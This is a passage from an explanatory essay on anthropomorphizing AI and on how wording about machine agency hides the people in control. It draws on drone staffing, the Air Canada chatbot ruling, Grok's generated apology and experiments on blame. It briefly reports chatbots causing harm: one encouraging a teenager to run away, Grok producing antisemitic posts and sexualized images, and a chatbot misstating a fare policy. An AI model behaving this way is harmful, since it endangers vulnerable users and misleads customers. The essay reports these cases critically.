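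Maeda and Stark, whose conceptual analysis Freire and colleagues also summarize, suggest several ways in which chatbots come to seem caring. Users may, for example, feel that a chatbot knows them, take its expressions of concern as empathy, or assume that the company monitors conversations more closely than it does. This last mistake is the reverse of forgetting the people behind a machine, because the user imagines more human control than there is.

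A one-sided attachment needn't be harmful. Most children who love teddy bears come to no harm, but a chatbot, unlike a teddy bear, answers. Dean describes the case of Sewell Setzer III, an American teenager who spent months in increasingly intimate conversations with a Character.AI chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character. The chatbot told him it loved him and encouraged him to run away from home. He died by suicide in early 2024, and his parents blame the company for manipulating him. One case can't establish how often chatbots contribute to a death, or how much this one did, but it shows how serious the alleged harms are.

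### Seeing people as machines

Blurring the line might also change how people see each other. Mechanomorphism means attributing machinelike qualities to something that isn't a machine, including a person. The psychologist R. H. Waters proposed the word in 1948 as an opposite of anthropomorphism. Freire and colleagues argue that anthropomorphizing machines can lead people to see humans as machinelike.

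Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, tested this in five main experiments, all preregistered and run online. In each, some participants saw or read about a machine that seemed socially and emotionally capable, while others saw or read about one that seemed less so. The table gives the main results.

| Participants | More emotional machine | Comparison | What the researchers measured | Result |
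|---|---|---|---|---|
| 195 | A robot dancing | The same robot doing parkour | Support for poor working conditions (1 to 7) | 3.04 vs. 2.64 |
| 451 | A robot dancing | The same robot doing parkour | Dehumanization of people in general (1 to 7) | 3.32 vs. 2.99 |
| 651 | A virtual therapy program | A program that summarizes surveys | Dehumanization of people in general (1 to 7) | 3.12 vs. 2.86 |
| 280 | AI that responds to emotions | AI with emotional limitations | Choosing an Amazon gift card after reading about its warehouses | 65% vs. 52% |
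| 331 | A customer service assistant that adapts to emotions | An assistant that summarizes customer information | Giving a 25-cent bonus to support the mental health of service staff | 37% vs. 50% |

The poor working conditions included replacing factory workers' meals with shakes and housing workers in tiny capsule rooms. The dehumanization scale measured, for instance, how far participants saw people in general as "mechanical and cold, like a robot".

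Kim and McGill explain the results by assimilation, in which thinking about one example moves a person's judgment of a whole category toward it. For instance, people who have just thought about a politician caught in a scandal trust politicians in general less. Similarly, a machine that seems to have feelings may seem similar enough to a person to affect how people judge humans. People still rate the machine as much less human than a person, so assimilation lowers their rating of humans. In the gift card experiment, participants rated AI and an average person on a scale from 0 (a pure object) to 100 (a fully developed human). Compared with the other article, the article about emotionally capable AI raised the average rating of AI from 27 to 41 and lowered the rating of a person from 83 to 78.

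People are more likely to use an example as a contrast if it is too extreme. The second experiment tested this by telling some participants that the robot could also see infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays. Among these participants, those who watched it dance dehumanized others less than those who watched it do parkour (averages of 2.83 and 3.16). This counts against the idea that people look down on humans because machines outperform them. The result didn't change when Kim and McGill accounted for how threatened participants felt by the robot.

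The therapy program experiment is the most relevant to the difference between human likeness and agency. A third group read about a program that made complex medical diagnoses. It was rated higher than the survey program on agency, meaning thinking and acting with intention, but about the same on experience. This group dehumanized others no more than the group that read about the survey program, with averages of 2.92 and 2.86. So the effect seems to come from attributing feelings to a machine, and attributing intelligence alone isn't enough. Participants weren't asked whether anyone was directing the programs, so the experiment doesn't directly test the effect of independent agency.

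The effects are fairly small, and Kim and McGill measured them shortly after people saw the machine. The gift card experiment also has a weak comparison group. The article about AI's limitations said that machines lack "the intrinsic human empathy and intuition" needed to connect deeply with people. That praise may have raised readers' opinion of humans, so the other article might not have lowered it. The therapy experiment avoids this problem because the description of the survey program wasn't about the limits of machines.

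*Blurring the Boundary between Consumers and Consumption Objects* reports four studies in which people who were more inclined to anthropomorphize were also more inclined to dehumanize others and to support dehumanizing policies. These findings are consistent with the results above but can't establish cause, because a third factor could be responsible for both tendencies. A few minutes with a dancing robot also can't show whether the effect lasts. The Oxford Internet Institute's project *The Social Effects of AI Interaction* uses a randomized trial to examine how people come to see others as they use language models over a longer period.

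### Moving the border

People who learn about AI may also change their minds about what makes someone human. For experiments published in 2023, Santoro and Monin, then at Stanford, drew up a list of 20 human attributes. Ten were shared with AI, such as using logic and remembering things, and ten were distinctive to humans, such as having a sense of humor and feeling love. A survey of 200 people confirmed the division. Respondents rated humans as more capable on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

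In the main experiment, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable qualities of trees, then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who read about trees did, according to *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023), Stanford's account of the research. The researchers had also expected them to rate the shared attributes as less essential, but they didn't. Further experiments, with nearly 5,000 participants in all, showed the same pattern, even when people were only told that AI was improving.

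Here a machine makes people value human feeling more, which seems to conflict with Kim and McGill's results, but the two pairs of researchers asked different questions. Someone can believe that love is essential to being human and still think that the stranger on the phone is a bit mechanical. The machines also differed. Santoro and Monin's participants could still see love and humor as distinctly human because they thought AI had neither, while Kim and McGill described machines that seemed to be acquiring emotions too.

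The results count against Wanenchak's claim that blurring exposes the idea of a pure humanity as a lie. Faced with machines that could do more human things, Santoro and Monin's participants put more weight on the things machines couldn't do. They moved the border between human and machine but kept defending it, which fits Haraway's description of a border war fairly well. Something similar may be happening in art. *Moving the Goal Posts* reports that people who had first judged an AI-made sculpture then judged a human-made one with more emphasis on criteria that apply less well to AI.

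Santoro and Monin collected their data before ChatGPT made language models widely familiar, and people may no longer feel sure that love and humor are uniquely human. In a 2024 study by Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, participants exposed to ChatGPT questioned whether only human minds can feel and act, according to *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*, a newsletter post by the developmental psychologist pilyoung. If that finding holds up, some people are abandoning the line between human and machine instead of redrawing it. Wanenchak might welcome this, but Kim and McGill's results suggest that it may lead people to treat each other worse.

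### Whether it is the less malignant act

When Wanenchak called anthropomorphizing the "less malignant" kind of storytelling in 2013, she was thinking of CD players, film robots and a Mars rover on Twitter. She was probably right about such things. Naming a CD player is unlikely to make anyone indifferent to warehouse workers. Kim and McGill found that an AI agent with a humanlike appearance made people less willing to give to a humanitarian charity, but in a supplementary study, an ordinary product without AI that had superficially humanlike features did not.

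Siri was available in 2013, but it couldn't hold the kind of conversation that Roose had. Roger's owner has to invent his whole personality, and she can stop whenever she likes. A companion chatbot keeps giving its user new reasons to think that it cares, and the company that runs it may profit from keeping her talking. Wanenchak considered neither the harm to the user, who may come to depend on the chatbot, nor the possible harm to other people, whom she may see as slightly less human.

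This doesn't show that anthropomorphizing is now the worse of the two acts. Nobody has measured how many users come to harm, and the experiments found small effects over short periods. The harms also differ in kind. Setzer's parents blamed the company, so the chatbot's humanlike manner didn't hide from them who had built it, whatever their son believed about it. Saying that a drone acted on its own may do no emotional harm to anyone who hears it, but it can leave a family with nobody to hold responsible. Wanenchak's ranking therefore can't be "obvious" for chatbots, and defending it would require evidence of how much harm results when people lose sight of who is in control.

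## How talk of machine agency hides the people in control

A sentence like "the drone killed him" mentions none of the people involved. Keeping a single U.S. Air Force drone patrol going around the clock takes nearly 200 people, according to *Busted, top 10 RPA myths debunked*, an article by Barclay, an Air Force public affairs sergeant. Like the 185 people Greene counts behind one strike, they include pilots, launch crews and analysts who study the video. Others maintain the aircraft and the communications equipment.

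The number of people depends on what we count. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* gives about 170 for a patrol of Predators or Reapers, the armed models. It gives about 260 for the Global Hawk, a high-flying surveillance aircraft, and about 160 of them analyze images. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) lists four aircraft and a 30-person video crew for a 24-hour patrol, and notes that some of the analysts may be private contractors. The figure drops to ten if we count only the people who fly one aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AETC Working to Reduce Number of Airmen Required to Fly RPAs*. Wanenchak's "over a hundred" is therefore reasonable for a patrol.

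None of these counts includes the people who write the software and build the hardware. *Popular (Mis)Conceptions & the Perpetual Rise of the Machines*, Elish's CASTAC post about the NOVA documentary, adds them. Barclay's list also omits the commander who orders a strike and the lawyer who reviews it, although they have far more control over a killing than a mechanic does. Engineers determine what the aircraft can detect and carry, and programmers determine how it responds to commands. In Kabul, the serious mistakes were in interpreting what the cameras showed. So most of the 200 people have little influence on whether a missile hits the right car, and a list of everyone involved doesn't tell us whom to blame.

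### "Unmanned" and "remotely piloted"

Several senior officers objected to the usual names for military drones because the names leave out the people who control them. Gen. Norton Schwartz, the Air Force chief of staff, said in WGBH's *Air Force Chief Leaves Legacy in the Sky* (2012), "Nor are they unmanned, actually." Lt. Gen. David Deptula, who ran Air Force intelligence and surveillance, called the official terms misleading. He said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not Like Hula Hoops* that a man or woman controls the aircraft and "they just don't happen to be in the airplane".

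Gen. Martin Dempsey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters in 2014 that they would never hear him say "drone" or "unmanned". He preferred "remotely piloted aircraft" because he thought the other words suggested that the aircraft made their own decisions and carried out strikes "without oversight by responsible human beings". He added that more than 80 people were involved with each aircraft, according to Defense One's *A drone by any other name is … an RPA?* (2014).

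The officers had other reasons to prefer the new name. In 2011 the Air Force trained 350 drone pilots and only 250 fighter and bomber pilots, and "unmanned" is an odd word for what those 350 people do. In 2020 GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems*, a report by the U.S. government's auditors, found that the service had too few pilots and sensor operators to meet its staffing targets for these aircraft. Dempsey was also defending the strikes when he said that the same standards apply to these aircraft as to any other weapon. But oversight by responsible human beings is not much of a guarantee, since the Kabul strike had it too.

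The preferred name, "remotely piloted", brings back the pilot but leaves out the analysts and the commander. A reader who knows only the name might suppose that a lone pilot picks the targets. The name also didn't fully catch on. Defense One noted that the Pentagon's 25-year plan for these aircraft was called the "Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap", and even Barclay mentions the service's "long history of unmanned flight".

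Wanenchak suspected that some part of us wants to leave out human responsibility. That may be true of some people, but here the generals were pointing out the human role that much of the public and the press had left out. An institution can have good reasons to emphasize human control, especially when it wants its conduct to look lawful.

### Control removed in fact and in words

Dempsey's correction was right because people were flying the aircraft. If a weapon picked its own targets after launch, "remotely piloted" would be false, and saying that it fired without a pilot's command would not hide anyone controlling it at that point.

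Even then, people would still control a good deal. Johnson and Verdicchio imagine a drone that someone has programmed to select targets and fire under certain conditions. People still decide when to launch it and what information to give it at the start. They monitor it and decide whether to change its instructions or call it back. Engineers could automate the return too, but somebody would still have to decide whether to launch the drone and into what situation.

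Engineers usually remove human control one part at a time, and the parts that remain may be important, but a speaker can leave out everyone involved in a single sentence. "The drone decided to attack the convoy" may fairly describe the last few seconds of a flight, but it leaves out the officer who sent the drone to a road full of trucks.

Descriptions can also overstate human control. An officer might say that a crew had the weapon under control throughout, when the crew had only seconds to stop it and no clear view of the target. That account could get the crew into serious trouble.

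### Sociotechnical blindness

Johnson and Verdicchio use the term "sociotechnical blindness" for overlooking all the people involved in making AI systems and all the decisions this takes. People choose which research to fund, what instructions to write, what hardware to connect, where to use the resulting system and who will watch over it.

As a remedy, the two propose calling a program, with or without a body, a "computational artefact" and using "AI system" for the artefact together with the people and institutions that put it to use. In the Kabul case, the aircraft would be an artefact and the strike cell part of the system. This lets us say that the system failed although the aircraft worked. But most people already use "AI system" for the software alone, so a reader who hears that the system failed will probably think of a bug.

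The blindness also makes machines seem less predictable than they are. Johnson and Verdicchio mention a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racial slurs from Twitter users and began tweeting them. Someone who hears only that the bot turned racist might wonder what it would do next. If they knew that Microsoft had released a program that learned to tweet from other people's tweets, they could guess fairly well that it might tweet something worse but wouldn't start using online banking. The designers might have avoided the slurs by testing the program for them or watching it more closely at the start.

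According to Johnson and Verdicchio, this blindness allows AI researchers to believe that their systems came about without human intervention. This seems unlikely, since the researchers themselves intervene. They more likely know about the human decisions and leave them out because their colleagues know about them too. The omission becomes a problem when the same description reaches people who don't. Pictures can have a similar effect. Elish observes that most news stories about drones carry a photograph of the aircraft in flight, with no people in the frame.

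### Leaving people out of a sentence

Grammar makes it easy to omit people. The table shows three common ways of doing this, using the Kabul strike.

| Device | Sentence | Who is missing | With the people restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine as subject | The drone struck the car. | The crew and the strike cell | A U.S. crew struck the car in an operation run by a strike cell in Qatar. |
| The passive without a doer | The car was struck. | Everyone, and the drone as well | The same |
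| A noun in place of a decision | A misidentification led to the strike. | Whoever misjudged the driver | The strike cell mistook an aid worker for an attacker. |

Of the three devices, only making the machine the subject gives the drone grammatical agency, or the role of doer in the sentence. The other two hide people without attributing anything to a machine. But they leave the doer unnamed, so if the next sentence mentions a drone, a reader may assume the drone acted.

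These devices often appear together. Chandler quotes a 2015 headline about a British-born member of Islamic State, "Hacker Killed by Drone Was Islamic State's 'Secret Weapon'". The headline uses the passive, and the only agent it gives is the drone. The 1953 caption that compared the Firebee to a parasite also uses the passive and mentions no operator. The aircraft's speed and maneuverability "are controlled from the ground by means of a black box", which sends signals to its electronic "brain".

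In July 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, apologized for antisemitic posts by its chatbot Grok. The company had investigated and found that the root cause was "an update to a code path", according to NewsNation's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*. The noun "update" hides the people who presumably wrote and released it, but it doesn't hide xAI, which apologized in its own name.

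Making a machine the subject of a sentence is little evidence by itself that the sentence hides the people in control. If a newspaper reports that a truck hit a cyclist, readers assume that somebody was driving, because they know how trucks work. "The drone struck the car" has the same grammar, and it hides the crew only from readers who don't know about them or don't think of them. Fewer people know who controls a credit-scoring program than who controls a truck, so the same grammar can hide more when the sentence is about the program.

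Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) recommends that lawmakers use "decide" only for people and institutions. The phrase "AI makes a decision" doesn't distinguish a program's output from somebody's choice to use it. Following this recommendation, we would say that the program in the loan example scored the applicant and the bank decided to refuse her. A law could state which contractor runs the face-matching software, who trained it, and what counts as a match, instead of saying that AI verifies identity.

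Naming the people in control need not take more space, even in a headline. "U.S. strike kills ten" is shorter than "Drone strike kills ten", and readers can tell from it whom to ask about the strike.

### From origin to blame

Experimenters have since tested whether such wording changes whom people blame. The reason for expecting that it would is an argument that critics of this language often leave implicit:

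1. "The drone decided to fire" presents the drone as the origin of the act.
2. People blame whatever they take to be the origin of a harmful act.
3. So people who accept the sentence blame the drone, and stop blaming those who control it.

The first step is sound if listeners take the sentence at face value. The second has many everyday exceptions. If a dog bites a mail carrier, the bite originates with the dog, since nobody told it to bite, but the mail carrier still expects the owner to pay. If a bakery's delivery driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, people will blame her for that choice, but the bakery will usually be responsible too because she was working for it. The fact that the dog or the driver is an agent doesn't relieve the owner or the bakery of responsibility.

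When a dog does harm, nearly all the blame goes to its owner, because a dog can't take much. A bakery's driver can take plenty of blame for an accident, and the bakery may still have to pay in full. Both cases count against the assumption that the amount of blame is fixed, so that blaming the agent more means blaming the person in charge less.

The argument therefore also needs the premise that nobody was in charge. If a stray dog bites the mail carrier, there is no owner to pursue. Someone who says only that a drone decided to fire hasn't claimed that nobody was in charge of it, but saying that it acted entirely on its own comes much closer to claiming that. This is why independent agency matters more for blame than agency as such. A listener who knows that the Air Force owns the drone can accept that it decided to fire and still blame the Air Force.

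Recognizing a machine as an agent can even increase its owner's share of the blame. An owner who lets her dog run loose knowing that it bites is more to blame than one whose dog has never bitten anyone before. Similarly, a company that says its product acts unpredictably has admitted that it knew the risk of releasing it.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Air Canada tried something like the stray-dog defense in a small claims case in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on the airline's website on 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, while looking for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot told him that he could travel first and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to the airline's page with the real policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought tickets there and back for C$1,630.36 and applied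 six days later. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal decision, records the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The airline didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, concluded that Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". The famous "separate legal entity" phrase is his paraphrase of the airline's position, and the decision doesn't quote Air Canada using it.

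Rivers answered that the chatbot, though interactive, was still just part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a chatbot or a static page. He saw no reason why Moffatt should have known to trust one part of the site over another. Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so he ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

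With this answer, Rivers rejected the first step of the argument about blame, because a chatbot that is like a web page isn't the origin of anything. Rivers could have accepted that step and still ruled against the airline, because an airline is normally responsible for what its staff tell customers. Air Canada's argument was broad enough to cover its human staff too. If it had succeeded, Moffatt might have had no better claim after bad advice from an employee.

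The case is good evidence that a company may try to distance itself from its chatbot, but it doesn't show that the attempt persuades anyone. Moffatt pursued the airline from the start, and Rivers rejected its argument. Rivers also didn't need to find out who had written the chatbot's answers or failed to check them, because the law can hold a company responsible for what its people do without identifying them.

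### Machines that nobody can predict

Andreas Matthias, a computer scientist, argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody may be in control of some machines. Traditionally, he wrote, people hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. But machines that learn, such as those using neural networks, keep changing after they leave the factory, and their makers and operators in principle cannot predict what they will do. Matthias concluded that we can't hold these people morally responsible or liable. In his view, society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

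If he is right, someone who says that the machine did it may not be hiding anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* puts his point as a matter of degree: the less people can directly control a technology, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it.

In one of Matthias's hypothetical examples, the robot dog Aibo experiments with different ways of moving and finds that galloping makes its battery last longer. It gallops around the apartment and injures a small child. Matthias considers this unforeseeable, so he concludes that nobody can justly be held responsible. Johnson and Verdicchio reply that the designers gave the robot the goal of saving power and the ability to gallop, and should also have given it the goal of avoiding obstacles.

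Their reply works well for Aibo. The designers may not have foreseen the galloping, but anyone could foresee that a moving robot might run into a child. A dog owner can't predict which visitor her dog will bite, either. She needs to foresee only the kind of harm, and people can often do that for a home robot too.

The reply is weaker as a general answer, because it depends on hindsight. After an accident, we can nearly always name a safeguard that would have prevented it, but designers have to think of safeguards in advance. That is hardest for software that can operate a general-purpose computer, because such software can do harm in so many ways.

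Matthias also treats moral blame and liability together, although someone can be liable without being to blame. Lawmakers can require a manufacturer to pay for injuries whether or not anyone was at fault. Injured people would then be compensated, though there might still be nobody who deserved blame.

His argument is weak where it claims that doing without learning machines is unrealistic. That may be true for society as a whole, but the decision is usually made by one organization about one job. Air Canada could have answered questions about bereavement fares with the page it already had. Someone who puts an unpredictable machine into a job where it can hurt people can answer for that decision without having predicted exactly what the machine would do.

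### Blame that lands on the nearest person

People can also blame the wrong human. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how they blame an operator who had only limited control over an automated system. While a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, Elish writes that a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

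One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspaper headlines blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been minor. But the managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and kept the reactor running, and they had directed workers to cut corners in testing valves.

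In 2009 Air France Flight 447 fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly the plane themselves. One of them pulled the nose up, which is the wrong response to a stall. The stall warning stopped when the nose was so high that the computer treated the readings as invalid, and it sounded again whenever a pilot began to lower the nose, which was the correct move. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. American news reports emphasized the pilots' loss of "cognitive control". CNN mentioned only late in its story that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

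Neither case fits the argument that people are blamed less when a machine seems to act. The headlines mentioned people, but the wrong ones, or at least too few. Elish notes that "human error" generally means the operator's error, not the designer's. So a rule that writers should always mention a human wouldn't be enough, because "remotely piloted" follows that rule by mentioning only the human nearest the controls.

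A high opinion of a machine can help create a crumple zone. In 1986 a newspaper article about an earlier Airbus model said the plane's computers would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". If everyone believes the computer can't fail, only the pilot is left to blame after a crash. Praise for the machine and blame for its operator both draw attention away from the designers, managers and regulators.

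Elish doesn't claim that the operators were blameless. The Flight 447 pilots could have recovered from the stall while the plane was still above 30,000 feet, and the Three Mile Island crew did turn off the pumps. To judge whether they got too much of the blame, we would have to estimate how much control they had, which she describes but doesn't measure. She chose her cases to illustrate the pattern, so they can't show how common it is.

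Elish offers a counterexample. In the mid-1980s a computerized radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses. Its display indicated that it hadn't delivered a dose when it had, so technicians repeated the treatment. A newspaper blamed a "Computer Mistake" in its headline, and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer. Elish points out that these accidents became public only after months of inquiry, whereas crumple zones tend to form right after a dramatic accident. In this case blaming the computer seems to have led people toward the company that made it, the opposite of what critics of such language expect.

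### Grok's apology

In all these cases, talk of what a machine did or could do affected who got the blame, and it rarely mattered whether the machine seemed human. It did matter with an apology in early 2026. Users of the social network X had been getting Grok to produce sexualized images of women and underage girls. A post from Grok's account then expressed deep regret for one such image of two young girls. The post, signed "Sincerely, Grok", called the incident "a failure in safeguards" and said that "xAI is reviewing to prevent future issues".

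Ball (2026) explains in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* that a user had asked Grok for a "heartfelt apology" and the chatbot generated one. Nobody at xAI had issued the statement. When Reuters asked the company for comment, it received only the stock reply "Legacy Media Lies". Reuters nevertheless ran the headline "Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of 'minors in minimal clothing' on X", quoted in The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*. Newsweek reported that Grok had apologized, and the Guardian reported in a subheading that xAI had said it was working to improve its systems. Reuters later amended its story.

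The journalists had some excuse, because a reader of X couldn't easily tell a company statement from a chatbot's output when both might come from the same account. Half a year earlier, according to *xAI and Grok apologize for 'horrific behavior'* (Ha, 2025), Grok's posts about its antisemitic outbursts had appeared to be an official statement from xAI. But a second request would have shown that Grok's statement depended on the prompt. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) describes another version, signed "Unapologetically, Grok", that told critics to log off. Other users had the apology rewritten in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, the clumsy alien from *Star Wars*.

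Newsweek's headline anthropomorphized Grok by treating it as something that could be sorry. The Guardian's made a different mistake by attributing the chatbot's words to the company, when no person had made the statement. Both headlines hid the fact that nobody at xAI had answered for the images. In a passage Ball quotes, Parker Molloy, who collected the headlines for The Present Age, called the framing "a gift to tech companies that would rather not answer for their products' failures".

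Attributing agency to Grok was part of this, since the text had it admit that it "generated and shared" the image. But the admission alone would hardly have passed for an answer. If Grok had output an error report about generating a prohibited image, reporters would probably still have asked xAI what it meant to do about it. The regret and the signature made the text look like the reply they were waiting for, and it took the place of one from the company. By contrast, Penny's sorrow about the loan appeared in the same sentence as the bank's refusal, so readers could still see who had made the decision.

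A chatbot's human likeness can work against the company that made it. Ball also describes a lawsuit in which publishers accuse Google of training its Gemini chatbot on copyrighted books. Their complaint quotes Gemini "confirming" that a particular novel was in its training data, as if this were a confession. On the prevailing view, a chatbot has no access to its training data and so can't confirm this.

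Grok's apology had a similar defect, because the program that generated its promise of a review at xAI had no means of checking whether anyone there was conducting one. When a company itself announces a review, reporters can ask it a month later what the review found.

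## Experiments that separate the two

Grok's apology contained regret, a signature and an admission that Grok had made the image, so we can't tell from this case alone which of these misled reporters. An experimenter can vary one feature and keep the others the same. Researchers have run several experiments on trust and blame, but most varied human qualities and agency together, or only one of the two.

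### A car called Iris

Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014), in *The Mind in the Machine*, came close to separating the two acts with a driving simulator. They randomly assigned 100 people to one of three cars. The first was an ordinary car that participants drove themselves. The second could control its own steering and speed once the participant pressed buttons on the steering wheel, and an experimenter explained its features from a script. The third was the same self-driving car with a name, Iris, and a recorded female voice that delivered much the same script.

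Participants rated the car after a drive of about six minutes. During a second drive, another vehicle pulled out in front of them and hit the right side of their car. The researchers designed the crash to be unavoidable (though one participant avoided it) and clearly the other driver's fault. The table shows the average scores, which are standardized in every row except the first, so 0 is roughly the average for all participants.

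| | Ordinary car | Self-driving car | Self-driving car called Iris |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Anthropomorphism" (0 to 10) | 2.63 | 5.86 | 7.30 |
| Trust that participants reported | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Calmness in the crash | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.39 |
| Blame for the car and its makers | −0.60 | 0.47 | 0.11 |

Participants said they trusted the self-driving cars more than the ordinary one, but not that they trusted Iris significantly more than the car without a name. But in the crash, people with Iris were clearly calmer, while people in the nameless self-driving car were no calmer than people driving themselves. The researchers measured calmness by heart rate and by having 42 students rate from videos how startled each person looked. They interpreted calmness as trust, though a friendly voice might relax people whatever they think of the car's driving.

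People blamed the nameless self-driving car much more than the ordinary one (d = 1.29). Giving the self-driving car a name, gender and voice reversed about a third of that increase (d = .44, p = .03). Agency and human features therefore had opposite effects on blame, which would be hard to explain if attributing agency to a machine were the same as anthropomorphizing it.

The increase is less surprising, because participants steered the ordinary car themselves and had little reason to blame it. The self-driving car actually took over part of the control, so we can't learn from the increase what happens when someone merely talks as if a machine were in control.

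Waytz and colleagues think that participants blamed Iris less because they found the car more competent, and that people rarely blame a competent driver for an accident someone else caused. If so, the result depends on the kind of accident. If Iris had run a red light, participants might have blamed the car more because they expected better of it, or less because they liked its voice. The experiment couldn't test either possibility because the car never caused an accident.

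It is also unclear how human the voice made Iris seem. The "anthropomorphism" score averaged four questions, which asked about the car's intelligence and its ability to "feel" what was going on nearby, foresee events and plan a route. These mostly concern agency, one of the two dimensions of mind perception. The question about feeling was probably about sensors, and nobody asked whether Iris could be frightened or sad. A self-driving car can plan a route, so a participant who rated it highly may just have been describing it correctly. That would explain why the score rose more when the car began to drive itself than when it got a name and a voice. The voice evidently made the car seem more capable, but we can't tell from this scale whether it also made the car seem able to feel.

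The blame score combined ratings of how responsible the car, its designers and the company were with ratings of whether the car should be destroyed and its engineer and the company punished. The lower score for Iris could therefore mean that people blamed the car less, the company less, or both. The ratings were closely correlated, so participants who blamed the car more also tended to blame its makers more. This counts against the idea that a machine draws blame away from its makers, although part of the correlation must come from drivers of the ordinary car, who had little reason to blame any of them.

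A grant from General Motors helped fund the research, and car companies would benefit if a name and a voice reduce blame for the manufacturer.

### Dr. A.I. and the company that made it

To test the effect of wording, an experimenter has to keep the events the same and change only how they are described. Psychologists had already done this with accidents caused by people. In one experiment, Fausey and Boroditsky had people read about a Mrs. Smith who reached for a napkin and set fire to a tablecloth. Readers blamed her more, and wanted her to pay more, when they read "she toppled the candle" than when they read "the candle toppled". Another team later replicated the result.

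In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) applied the idea to AI. Students at the University of South Carolina read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose dangerous health advice put many patients in the hospital. The sentences presented the AI as the doer in one version and as an instrument in the other. The students then rated how responsible the AI, the company that created it and the patients were, on a scale from 1 to 100. They also rated their own experience with AI. The researchers analyzed the answers of the 122 students who finished and could recall the story properly.

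Overall, participants held the company most responsible (70 on average), followed by the AI (49) and the patients (43). The averages did not differ between the two versions. Petersen and Almor didn't consider the averages very informative, because many people had chosen the bottom, middle or top of the scale. They instead used a statistical model for ordered ratings that included participants' experience with AI.

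In this model, participants with little experience of AI held the AI more responsible when it was described as the doer than when it was described as an instrument, but more experienced participants did not (p = .032 for the difference). Petersen and Almor also report that participants held the company less responsible when the AI was the doer (p = .036), and that this effect was stronger among the more experienced (p = .015).

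The second finding is what critics of AI talk would expect, but the statistics behind it are puzzling. In the model of the company's responsibility, the coefficient for wording is negative and the one for its interaction with experience is positive. Opposite signs normally mean that an effect shrinks or reverses as experience rises, not that it grows in the same direction. The wording may have lowered the company's responsibility among more experienced participants and had no effect, or even raised it, among the others, which would fit both the signs and the equal averages.

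On either reading, the more experienced participants were the most inclined to excuse the company. Petersen and Almor think the wording works through anthropomorphizing. In their view, people who know little about AI have no clear idea of how it works, so they accept the humanlike agent that the wording suggests, while people with more experience have a better idea and resist. This explains the ratings of the AI fairly well, but not the ratings of the company, which the wording affected most among the more experienced participants.

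Petersen and Almor suggest that the experienced participants saw the AI as a cause but held back from blaming it because they were unwilling to anthropomorphize it. If so, these participants attributed agency to the AI without attributing human qualities to it, and they still held the company less responsible. Alternatively, the wording may not have changed their view of the AI and may only have made them think less about the company. Neither explanation requires anthropomorphism, so the result supports the distinction better than it supports Petersen and Almor's account.

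The experiment can't settle the matter, because it didn't measure whether participants found Dr. A.I. humanlike. A questionnaire measured their general tendency to anthropomorphize, but the scores didn't help predict whom they held responsible. The title "Dr.," a humanlike cue, appeared in both versions. The participants also knew less about AI than the word "experienced" suggests. On a scale up to 100, half of them rated their experience at 10 or lower, and the average was about 20.

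Experience also mattered in some earlier research on robots. Petersen and Almor describe experiments by Kopp and colleagues in which factory workers found a robot more humanlike when they read that "Paul waits patiently" during the lunch break than when they read that someone had switched the "UR-5" to idle mode. Technology students showed no such effect. The "Paul" wording gave the robot a human name and called it patient, but it also made the robot the one acting, so it again changed anthropomorphism and attributed agency together.

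### Credit for a portrait

People can lose credit for good outcomes as well as escape blame for bad ones. In October 2018 Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait made with a machine learning program, for $432,500, more than 40 times its estimate. The auction house had announced that the portrait was "not the product of a human mind". All the money went to Obvious, the Paris art collective that had selected, printed and marketed the image. Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist, received none of it, although Obvious had apparently reused his published code with few changes.

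*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) used a story based on this case. The story had an AI and four human roles: an artist who trained the AI, a curator who chose the picture, a technologist who created the learning algorithm, and a crowd whose work supplied the training images. In some versions the picture sold at a prestigious auction house, and in others it led to a fine for breaking copyright law.

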